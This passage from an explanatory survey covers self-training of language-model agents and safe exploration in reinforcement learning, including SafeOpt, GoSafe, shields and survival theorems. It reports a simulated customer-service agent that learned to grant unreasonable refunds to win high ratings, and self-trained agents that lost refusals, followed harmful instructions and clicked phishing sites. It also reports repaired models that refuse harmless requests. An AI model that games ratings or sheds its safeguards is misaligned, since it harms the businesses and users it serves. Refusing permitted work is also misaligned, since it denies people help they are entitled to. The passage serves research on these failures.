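Other remedies bring in material from outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the questioner a few problems written by people and mixes human and generated problems in training. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes SPICE, which has the model write questions about passages from a large collection of documents. The passages give the model facts to check against and new subjects to ask about.

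### When the generator and the critic share a blind spot

A reviewer is less useful if it is the same model that wrote the tasks. In SENTINEL, Kimi-K3 diagnoses the failures, writes the tasks, reviews them and plays the customer. Suppose it misreads a rule in 10 of every 100 tasks. A reviewer that catches 80% of such errors would leave two. But if the reviewer misreads the rule the same way in five of those tasks, it would miss all five, plus one of the other five, leaving six.

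Running the solution wouldn't reveal the misreading, because the bank's software may carry out a forbidden refund just as it would a permitted one. If the agent follows the misreading in half of its attempts, the faulty answer key will mark those attempts as successes and the rest as failures. SENTINEL would then treat the task as especially useful because the results are mixed, and keep training the agent on the mistake.

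One protection against shared errors is to test the agent on tasks that the generator didn't write. SENTINEL's gains were on a separate benchmark, so such errors can't have dominated its training. They could still have limited the gains, or affected situations that the benchmark doesn't cover. R-Quest needs the same protection because GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions, then also measured how valid the later questions were. The mathematics tests had their own answers, so the rise in test scores is better evidence than the rise in measured validity.

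Independent answers can be wrong too. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 2,572 failed attempts at the bank tasks, they found some tasks that no correct agent could pass. In several, the agent had to close an account and could give a reason, which the software saved. The answer key contained no reason, so an agent that gave one failed. A problem generator that treated this failure as the agent's weakness would have written exercises to teach agents to leave the reason blank. Wang and colleagues fixed the faults they found before running their comparisons. SENTINEL's diagnosis of never-solved tasks can also identify faulty tasks, though Kimi-K3 makes that judgement as well.

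Even a critic that is independent of the agent can measure the wrong thing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that kept a memory of past conversations and the ratings customers gave it. The agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to rely on refunds to earn good ratings. The ratings measured whether customers were pleased, but not what the refunds cost the company.

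### Self-training can weaken safe behaviour

Most self-training rewards an agent for solving problems, regardless of how else the agent changes. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) gave three small models 500 steps of self-training and tested whether the models still refused harmful requests.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
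| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

These figures are for a method that trains on reasoning problems. Absolute Zero produced a similar decline, and in both cases much of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

Shao and colleagues found that Absolute Zero models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even though the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. They also tested SEAgent, a computer-use agent that sets itself tasks based on its recent failures. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

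Later studies found the same pattern in agents that learn from experience. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined even when the experience was harmless. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had adapted themselves completed more tasks in all but one of the combinations tested, though they also had significantly more safety failures.

Attempts to repair the damage afterwards have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. In the experience-driven study, adding refusals to an agent's experience reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agent also began to refuse harmless requests.

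Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during training. Adding a reward for safe answers slowed the decline, but the models also improved less at their tasks. A method called circuit anchoring did better. It identifies the internal features that contribute most to refusals, which make up under 2% of the total, and penalises changes to them. Refusal rates stayed above 95%, and the models improved about as much as they did without the penalty.

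At the recommended setting, the method kept refusals of harmless requests only "below 18%", so a model could still refuse about one in six. The article gives the strength of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, although in its tests a strength of 0.5 preserved only about 90% of refusals. The chosen features also don't account for all of a model's caution, since one model still refused 49% of harmful requests when the researchers switched them off completely.

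Tasks can also include refusals. Of the 932 bank tasks that Wang and colleagues built for supervised training, 580 required the agent to turn down a request, sometimes from a customer who kept asking. An agent that gives in fails the task, so it can't improve its score by becoming more compliant. The agent learns from these tasks which refunds and accounts to refuse, but they don't include requests to write malware.

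## How can an agent experiment without causing harm?

Self-training made some of the language models in the previous section less safe, but developers can test a finished model and decide not to release it. A taxi or a robot can do damage while it is still learning. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while keeping harm within a stated limit.

### What does "safe" promise?

Researchers use the word for three different promises, and each leaves something out.

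| Promise | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Average harm per session stays within a budget throughout training | A rare disaster |
| With high probability, no trial ever crosses the limit | A small chance of failure, stated in advance |
| The finished policy is safe | Any number of accidents during training |

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the usual methods for learning under constraints generally don't guarantee that the agent respects those constraints while it learns.

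A limit on average harm can still allow a disaster. Suppose a self-driving taxi practises emergency stops near a wall. Knocking over a plastic cone carries a penalty of 1, hitting the wall carries a penalty of 1,000, and the average penalty per session must not exceed 1. One way of practising knocks over a cone in every second session, for an average penalty of 0.5. Another never touches a cone but hits the wall once in 2,000 sessions on average, which also gives an average penalty of 0.5. Both are within the limit, but the second has a 39% chance of at least one crash over 1,000 sessions.

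A limit on the probability of a crash would distinguish them. If the taxi may have at most a 5% chance of hitting the wall across all 1,000 sessions, the chance in any one session has to be below about 1 in 20,000.

The designer could get the same protection from a limit on the average cost by raising the cost of a crash to 20,000, because a crash rate above 1 in 20,000 would then exceed the budget by itself. But cones count toward that budget too, so the limit would reject a careful driver who knocks over two cones a session and never goes near the wall. Mestres and colleagues point out that a suitable cost can make a limit on the average imply a limit on the probability, but the two limits are not equivalent.

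The strength of a safety guarantee also depends on whether its stated probability covers one trial or the whole of training. A 0.1% risk per trial becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 trials. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that all the policies its method tries stay within the limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of training rounds. To be 95% sure over 1,000 rounds, the designer has to set δ at 0.005%.

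### A separate budget for harm

The standard way to write down such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent's next situation depends on its present situation and its action, with some randomness, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The constrained version adds a cost with its own budget d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

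Here r is the reward and c is the cost of taking action a in situation s at step t. As before, E is an average and γ discounts later steps.

The agent's harm is limited separately from its reward, so that a high reward can't justify exceeding the limit. If a taxi's reward were its fares minus the cost of crashes, enough fares would justify a crash. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*.

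Discounting can make a budget more lenient than it looks. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts only 13% as much as a crash at the start.

The formula limits an average, so it corresponds to the first promise in the table. Mestres and colleagues use a more general form in which the cost can depend on the whole session. If a session's cost is 1 when anything goes wrong and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of an accident, and the same kind of constraint limits that probability.

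### SafeOpt: growing a set of safe settings

An agent with a budget knows what to avoid, but it still needs a way to try something new without going over. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed an influential method called SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It starts from a setting already known to be safe and works outwards.

Suppose a taxi without anti-lock brakes is looking for the best brake pressure on an unfamiliar surface. It approaches a barrier at 36 km/h and has 17 metres to stop, so it needs a deceleration of at least 3 m/s². Too little pressure won't slow it enough, and neither will too much, because the wheels will lock. The taxi starts with one pressure known to be safe, 40% of full pressure, and an assumption that changing the pressure by one percentage point changes the deceleration by at most 0.2 m/s². This limit on the slope is called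 a Lipschitz constant, L.

SafeOpt repeats four steps.

1. It computes a confidence interval for the deceleration at each pressure, from a lowest to a highest plausible value. It gets these from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that draws a smooth curve through the results so far, with a margin of error that widens away from them.
2. It adds a new pressure x′ to the safe set if some pressure x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h. Here ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible deceleration at x, and h is the minimum of 3 m/s². Even if the deceleration at x is as low as it plausibly could be, and then falls as steeply as possible on the way to x′, the taxi will still stop in time.
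3. Within the safe set, it picks out the pressures that might be the best one, and those that could enlarge the set if their results turned out well.
4. From these candidates, it tests the one with the widest confidence interval.

The table shows the tests as they move towards higher pressures, with an error of ±0.3 m/s². The safe set grows only from pressures that the taxi has tested, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

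| Pressure tested | Plausible deceleration afterwards (m/s²) | Highest pressure now in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.8 to 4.4 | 44% |
| 44% | 4.4 to 5.0 | 51% |
| 51% | 4.9 to 5.5 | 60% |
| 60% | 4.3 to 4.9 | 66% |
| 66% | 3.5 to 4.1 | 68% |
| 68% | 3.2 to 3.8 | 69% |

After the first test, for example, the lowest plausible value is 0.8 above the minimum, which is enough for a step of four percentage points at 0.2 per point. The steps get longer where the taxi brakes well and shorter as it approaches the point where the wheels lock.

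The taxi tests 66% and 68%, even though it already brakes harder at 51%, because only tests at the edge of the safe set can show whether there is a better setting further on. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a rule that always chose the most promising setting in the safe set. On 100 artificial functions, each with 100 different starting points, SafeOpt found better settings on average, because the other rule sometimes skipped a mediocre setting at the edge and got stuck.

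They also tested SafeOpt on recorded data. One set contained people's film ratings, with the average of all ratings as the minimum. Another came from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in injured rats, where a bad electrode setting can be painful. SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the minimum, while an ordinary upper confidence bound rule soon did. For one user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, the ordinary rule's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the minimum. Later in 2015, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* applied SafeOpt to the settings that keep a small drone stable.

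Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every test in the whole run is safe, and that SafeOpt eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach.

### When something better lies beyond a gap

An agent that explores safely may never reach the best safe setting. Suppose the surface is deep gravel. Pressures between 71% and 80% slow the taxi at less than 3 m/s², but at full pressure the locked wheels dig in and slow it at 5.8 m/s², more than any pressure below 71% does. SafeOpt will stop at about 70%. Repeating the tests narrows the confidence intervals, but no result below 71% can show that a pressure above 80% is safe, because the deceleration might keep falling as the pressure rises.

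*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can find safe regions that are separated from the one it starts in. SafeOpt uses only the outcome of each trial, whereas GoSafe also monitors the robot during the trial and can interrupt it. GoSafe first explores as SafeOpt does, then learns which states of the robot (such as its position and speed) each safe setting can recover from. Next, it tries settings outside the safe set, switching to a known safe one if the robot reaches the edge of the states it can recover from. If a trial finishes without interruption, GoSafe has found a new safe region and explores outwards from there.

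In the gravel example, the taxi needs about 10.2 metres to stop at 51% pressure, assuming the lowest plausible deceleration of 4.9 m/s². It has 17 metres, which leaves 6.8 to spare, or about 0.7 seconds of travel. It can therefore try full pressure for half a second and go back to 51% if the result is poor. Even if full pressure doesn't slow it at all, it can still stop in time.

This assumes that trouble develops slowly enough to interrupt, and that the trial doesn't leave the taxi in a state where 51% no longer works, such as sliding sideways. Baumann and colleagues proved that GoSafe finds the best safe setting overall under suitable assumptions, and they demonstrated the method on a real pendulum.

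### What if the confidence intervals are wrong?

SafeOpt's proof assumes a safe start, a correct limit on the slope, and confidence intervals that contain the true values at every setting throughout the run. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same three assumptions for an agent that moves from state to state. Its proof infers that each new state is safe from the safety of an earlier one, back to the start. A single wrong interval can therefore lead the agent to accept an unsafe state, which it may then rely on to approve others.

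The width of the intervals is the hardest part to get right. Sui and colleagues' theorem uses √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, with

β = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ)

In this formula, B limits how complicated the true curve can be, γₜ measures how much the first t tests could reveal about it, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If γₜ is only 1 and δ is 1%, the interval at the tenth test extends more than 300 standard deviations each way, which is so wide that the agent would never approve anything new.

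In practice, people set the width of the confidence bounds to a number such as two, three or four standard deviations. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that all the implementations they knew of used such a shortcut, which invalidates the safety guarantee. To test the consequences, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function.

| How SafeOpt set its intervals | Runs with at least one unsafe test, out of 10,000 |
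|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| A newer formula, with B's counterpart set to a quarter of its true value | 1,338 |
| The newer formula with the true value | 0 |

The newer formula gives much narrower intervals than the original. The team ran it with δ at 1%, which allows about 100 bad runs. It had none when given the right information, but 13 times the allowed number when given the wrong information.

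The formula needs an upper limit on the curve's "norm", a number that grows as the curve varies more sharply, and this limit is hard to obtain. Fiedler and colleagues knew the norm because they had built the function themselves. For a real brake or robot, they found no way to work out a limit from what engineers normally know. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because it widens the intervals until exploration stops. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) concluded in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a short version for control engineers, that nobody can currently ensure that these methods are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on the norm.

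Their alternative, LoSBO, decides what is safe from the slope limit and the largest possible measurement error alone. A setting x′ is safe if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

where y is the measured result at x and E is the largest possible error. For the taxi, with E at 0.3, this gives the same safe set as the table of brake tests. The Gaussian process still helps to choose which safe setting to test, but a mistake in it can no longer cause an unsafe test. The guarantee is also certain and not just probable, provided that both limits are right. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO always explores far enough, although it did well in their simulations.

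The slope limit can be wrong too. Suppose the taxi is on wet cobbles, where its wheels lock abruptly, and its deceleration falls by 0.6 m/s² for every percentage point above 53%. After the test at 51%, it would still approve 60%, where its true deceleration might be about 1 m/s². If it had assumed a slope of 0.6, its first test would have let it go only to 41%, not 44%. Estimating the slope by experiment doesn't solve this, because those experiments must also be safe.

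*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its method deliberately overestimates the norm from data, and the paper includes a safety proof. Fiedler and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that engineers can at least interpret a slope, and can sometimes derive a limit from physics or a detailed simulation.

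### Falling back on a cautious policy

SafeOpt suits problems with a few settings to adjust. A robot that chooses a new action many times a second needs a different method, such as a cautious policy it can fall back on at any moment.

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, which might come from a simulator or old data. It also learns a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to the harm it predicts from taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy. It raises this prediction wherever the model is uncertain. If the total reaches the allowed limit, the cautious policy takes over.

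Ignoring the discount, suppose a small car has a cost budget of 10 and has already used 4. For a familiar route, it predicts a further cost of 3 and adds 2 for uncertainty, so the total is 9 and it can go ahead. For a shortcut it hardly knows, it predicts the same cost but adds 4 for uncertainty. The total is then 11, which is over budget, so the cautious policy takes over the driving. As the car gathers data, it adds less for uncertainty and can take more shortcuts.

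SOOPER plans its exploration inside the learned model. A practice run there ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and from that point the agent gets credit only for the reward that policy would be expected to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover whenever it can safely do better. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, so it keeps gathering data that will let it do more.

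The team proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also proved that the agent's average reward approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the true world always lies within the model's margin of error. That margin again depends on a known limit on the norm.

The tested version of SOOPER replaces the model in the proof with a group of neural networks and treats the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. The networks can all make the same wrong prediction, so the proof doesn't cover this version, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. SOOPER stayed within the limit in each of five simulated tasks, where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics. It learned a policy at least as good as that of any other method that stayed within the limit.

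Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres on a real track. In five training runs, the car's average cost stayed within the limit, and it ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. The researchers leave limits on the probability of reaching particular dangerous states to future work, so the guarantee still allows a rare disaster.

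### Checking a plan against several possible worlds

The amount SOOPER adds for uncertainty can be more cautious than necessary. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead sample several complete models of the world, each consistent with what the agent knows. They accept a policy only if it stays within the budget in all of them.

Suppose a car uses ten models to predict the safety penalty for a planned route, and the limit is 10. Nine models predict that the car will miss a tyre, for a penalty of 0, and the tenth predicts that it will hit the tyre, for a penalty of 50. The average is 5, so a method that checked only the average would accept the route. SBSRL rejects it because the tenth model's prediction exceeds the limit.

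SBSRL also explores differently, choosing the policy with the highest expected reward on the condition that it takes the car through enough uncertain territory to be informative. If the most rewarding trip already does that, the condition has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet the condition, there is little left to learn, and the agent stops exploring.

The proof of safety requires at least one of the sampled models to be close to the real world. The number of samples that guarantees this is

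M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of quantities that describe the agent's state, B is a limit on the norm, and φ depends on how close the match must be. With δ at 5%, B at 3 and φ at 2, one quantity needs about 2,000 samples, but four need about 590 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer were enough in practice. But with fewer samples, the proof no longer applies.

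SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward in two simulated tasks, swinging a pendulum upright and doing the same with a pendulum on a moving cart. When the team applied the limit only to the average model, the agent broke it in both tasks. On the task without the cart, SBSRL also learned faster than an earlier safe method that used its first three or five episodes only for exploration.

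The team also ran a hardware test, again with neural networks and a race car, but this time starting from recorded drives. They limited the energy the car could lose by hitting the tyres, so even a small limit permits gentle collisions. In three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

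Like SafeOpt, SBSRL can't pass through unsafe policies to reach safe ones beyond them, so its guarantee of a nearly optimal result covers only policies it can reach from the starting ones through a continuous series of safe changes.

### Slowing only the movements towards a limit

Another approach corrects every action just before the robot carries it out. A method called ATACOM does this using equations for how the robot moves and for the limits it must respect. As the robot nears a limit, such as the edge of a table, ATACOM reduces the part of its movement directed straight at the limit but doesn't change the part that runs along it.

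This method also slows movement directly away from the limit, so a robot near the edge has trouble leaving. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed this side effect. Their version calculates whether an action would bring the robot closer to each limit, and ignores the limits it is moving away from. If an arm near the edge tries to pull back at 10 cm/s, the original method might cut its speed to 3 cm/s, while the new one leaves it at 10 cm/s.

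The team tested the change in simulation on an air-hockey arm, a simpler flat version of the arm, and a drone that had to follow a target around an obstacle. Across 15 training runs per method, agents with directional constraints learned faster on every task and generally performed better at the end. Violations were close to zero and mostly no more frequent than with the original method, though the greater freedom sometimes led to more of them at the start of training.

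An ordinary learning method without constraints couldn't learn the full air-hockey task, so knowing the limits can help an agent learn as well as restrain it. The unconstrained method did learn on the drone and on one version of the flat arm, but its final policy still broke the limits.

The guarantee holds at every moment, not just on average, but it requires a perfect model of the robot and its limits. The equations for the simulated air-hockey arm left out the motors' forces and the low-level controller, so fast movements caused small violations. Magliano and colleagues also tried a version that learns the limits from data. In that version, directional constraints sped up learning when the agent controlled the arm's speed, but had no clear effect when it controlled acceleration.

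### Which results come from real machines?

Mestres and colleagues also ran their policies on two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The robots had learned in simulation, so the experiments show that a finished policy can work on hardware but don't test whether the robots could have learned there safely.

Their method keeps each policy update as close as possible to the change that would most improve performance, while still satisfying the constraint. They proved that, with high probability, any violation during training stays below a small amount that depends on the number of trial runs and on any consistent error in the agent's estimates. They say their practical version doesn't meet some of the proof's assumptions.

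| Method | What the proof limits | What it needs to know in advance | Where the learning took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Expected cost in every episode | A safe policy and a correct margin of error for the model | Simulation, and a real race car (five runs) |
| SBSRL | Expected cost in every episode | A safe policy, a limit on the norm, and enough samples | Simulation, and a real race car (three runs) |
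| Directional constraints | Violations at every moment | Exact equations for the robot and its limits | Simulation only |
| Mestres and colleagues' method | Average cost or the probability of an accident, apart from a small error | Limits on the error in its estimates | Simulation only |

Three or five successful training runs on a small car are encouraging, but they are too few to show that failures are rare. If each run had a 45% chance of breaking its limit, all five would still succeed about one time in 20.

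### A shield that blocks dangerous actions

Designers can also put a safeguard outside the learning agent. A shield is a separate program that checks the actions the agent proposes and replaces any that are too dangerous. The agent can use any learning method, because the shield can override its choices.

A typical shield calculates the agent's best chance of staying safe over the next several steps if it takes a given action. The shield allows the action if this chance is high enough, say 99%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows only the safest one and any that are almost as safe.

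The calculation normally requires the probability of every possible result of every action, which a designer rarely has. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of the possible results of each action and learns their probabilities as the agent explores. For a taxi, the designer would have to specify that braking hard on ice can end in a stop or a slide, but not how often each happens. The shield would not account for a result missing from the list, such as a slide that rolls the car over.

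While data are sparse, the shield can only estimate a range for each action's risk. In Brorholt and colleagues' example, an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

The cautious shield can prevent the agent from ever learning that the action was acceptable. If the action's true risk is 10%, a standard formula shows that the agent would need about 185 trials to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below 20%. About 18 of those trials would end in the unsafe state. The cautious shield blocks the trials, so the estimated range of the risk never narrows. The optimistic shield allows them and the accidents that result, which may be tolerable if the damage is as minor as scratched paint.

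These shields also check only the next few steps, without counting the risks the agent has already taken. An agent that takes a 1% risk on 50 separate occasions has a 39% chance of at least one accident, even though the shield approved every action.

### A person who can intervene

A human supervisor can recognise dangers that no designer put on a list. The supervisor needs to know what the agent is trying to do, what early signs of trouble look like, and which action will stop it, but doesn't need a table of probabilities. The early signs are easy to misread during an experiment. For example, a self-driving taxi that brakes hard on an empty road may be carrying out a planned test.

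The supervisor also needs time to react. In the 1.5 seconds a person might take, a car travels 21 metres at 50 km/h but only about six at 15 km/h. Slower trials make human supervision more useful, but a test at 15 km/h can't reveal everything about braking at 50. The supervisor's control also has to work in the state the agent has reached, and a brake pedal is little help once the tyres are sliding on ice.

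Even a good supervisor misses some cases. If one trial in 100 would end in a crash without the supervisor, and the supervisor prevents 95% of those crashes, one trial in 2,000 still ends in a crash, the same rate as for the taxi near the wall.

The agent's critic must also count an intervention as a bad result. If a supervisor grabs the wheel and the taxi stops safely, recording only the safe stop will reward the action that made the intervention necessary. The taxi would then repeat the mistake more often and rely on the supervisor to catch it every time.

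## What does caution cost, and can safety during learning be guaranteed?

An agent that damages itself beyond repair can't learn from the experience. If each unfamiliar action has a 0.1% chance of causing such damage, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 of them and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

An agent that takes a constant risk of ruin, however small, with every action will eventually be ruined. It can avoid this only if its risk per action keeps falling fast enough. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves after every 100 actions, the agent has about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. Half of the total risk falls in the first 100 actions, when the agent knows least.

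### Why most guarantees assume that the agent can recover

The regret bounds described earlier assume that an agent can try every option and recover its losses later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

Theorists usually rule out such crashes by assumption. Many assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any situation to any other. Others assume that someone returns the agent to its starting point after each attempt. Some compare the agent only with the best it could do from where it is now. By that measure, a taxi wrecked beyond repair is performing optimally, because no policy could do better from there.

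Plaut and colleagues show why some assumption is necessary with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which beforehand. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of choosing wrong, and later learning can't undo the mistake.

### Why an agent that keeps trying everything destroys itself

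Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with an apparently modest aim, asymptotic optimality. Such an agent must eventually do as well as the best policy available from its current position, though it may do any amount of damage on the way. It must do this in every computable environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

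Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer gets any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They use the word because they think an advanced agent in the real world could reach that state only by losing a great deal of its ability.

The proof assumes that the agent can't reach "heaven", a state where it would get nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that found such a state could safely stop exploring.

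1. Suppose a taxi has driven onto a frozen lake three times and will never do so again, although it keeps passing the lake.
2. Imagine another world that is identical to the real one until the taxi drives onto the lake a fourth time. From then on, the taxi gets the maximum reward forever.
3. The taxi never makes the fourth attempt, so its observations are the same in both worlds. In the imagined world, it misses the maximum reward every time it passes the lake, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.
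4. The agent has to be optimal in every computable world, including this one. It therefore can't stop after three attempts, or after any other number.
5. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the taxi, it survives 100 attempts with a probability of 37% and 1,000 with a probability of 0.004%. Over endless attempts, the probability is zero.

One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

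Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for a weaker aim, which requires the agent to be optimal only on average over time. The result holds as long as opportunities for destruction keep arising at a steady rate. Thompson sampling, extended to general environments, produces an agent that meets this weaker aim.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that simply maximises its expected reward, given its beliefs. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, in which later rewards count for slightly less. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of 0.5875 per step, so the agent should explore. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action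 will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop. It may miss a better reward as a result, but it no longer has to take every risk to look for one.

The theorem also concerns only what happens over endless time, so a taxi taken out of service after ten years may well survive. And it covers only agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. It doesn't apply to SafeOpt, which assumes a limit on how abruptly braking can change, but SafeOpt's safety depends on that limit being right.

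### Exploring only where the agent can get back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns the assumption that an agent can always recover into a rule that the agent must follow. The paper compares this to a skier avoiding valleys that have no lift. The designer chooses a safety level δ, and the agent may follow a plan only if it would have at least probability δ of getting home if recalled at a random time.

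This rule excludes some attractive plans. A rover may not go down a cliff that it can't climb back up, even if the ground below is harmless and full of interesting rocks. It also may not enter a place that certainly has a way out if it doesn't know which way that is. If either of two routes is equally likely to be the way out, and a wrong guess would strand the rover, its chance of returning is only 50%.

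Deciding whether any acceptable plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It keeps the guarantee but also rejects some plans that are safe enough. In one small example, the failure probability computed this way was twice the true one.

The experiment tested the method on a simulated rover, using a height map of a real two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees. Each explorer had 15,000 steps and was scored by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

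| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no minimum required chance of getting home soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much, so some caution improved exploration. But the most cautious rover learned only about a fifth as much as the one that accepted up to a 30% chance of not getting home. Requiring a 100% chance of getting home ruled out safe exploration altogether.

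A rover also needs to avoid danger on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the two requirements and tests them on a smaller patch of Mars. An explorer that ignored the return journey soon had no safe path to its next target. One that moved at random eventually attempted an unsafe action. A third stayed safe but covered little ground. In the same number of steps, the combined method covered over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach.

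### What safety limits cost

Refusing to explore can also be dangerous. Suppose a taxi makes 5,000 trips in a winter and meets unexpected ice on one trip in 2,000. That will happen two or three times, whether or not the taxi has tested its brakes on ice. If an unprepared taxi crashes on 10% of those occasions and a prepared one on 2%, preparation prevents an average of 0.2 crashes per taxi. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that shared its test results would avoid about 200 crashes. The testing would be worthwhile even if it wrecked a few empty cars in a closed yard.

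Limits on the agent's behaviour can also lower its performance, sometimes severely. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), agents had to infer from demonstrations what they must not do. Two existing methods reduced the safety cost by 91%, but kept only 14% and 20% of the baseline reward. In another comparison, one of those methods reduced the safety cost by 64% and earned a small reward of 0.76, while the article's method, SafeQIL, reduced it by about 94% but saw its reward fall to −0.62.

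Other comparisons found a much smaller loss of reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of two new methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. Both methods violated the safety limits substantially less than an unconstrained agent did, and their rewards stayed competitive. *CRAX* (2026), which introduces another set of test problems, notes that an agent within its safety limit can still earn more by finding a more refined strategy. A low reward under a safety limit may therefore result from the learning method rather than the limit.

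A limit doesn't reduce long-run performance if the best policy already respects it. It can improve performance when it blocks actions that would end learning, as in the Martian crater. The simulated air-hockey arm described earlier learned its full task only when it had built-in limits.

Caution hurts an agent most when the best policy lies beyond the limit, or when the agent needs data from close to it. On the deep gravel described earlier, SafeOpt never discovers that full brake pressure works best. A car that never uses more than a tenth of its tyres' grip can't determine how much grip they have.

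### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A mentor can show an agent what to do, so the agent doesn't have to try the dangerous alternative. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor at any step and be shown the action the mentor would take. The goal is for the agent to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often.

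They first proved that this is impossible in general. Suppose an agent takes a million actions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation. In each kind, one of two actions is right, and knowing the answer for one kind reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks the mentor 100 questions, it must guess in at least 99% of the kinds, and about half of those guesses will be wrong. If each wrong action has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, then after about 495,000 wrong actions the agent's chance of survival is about 0.0004%, whereas the mentor would have survived for certain.

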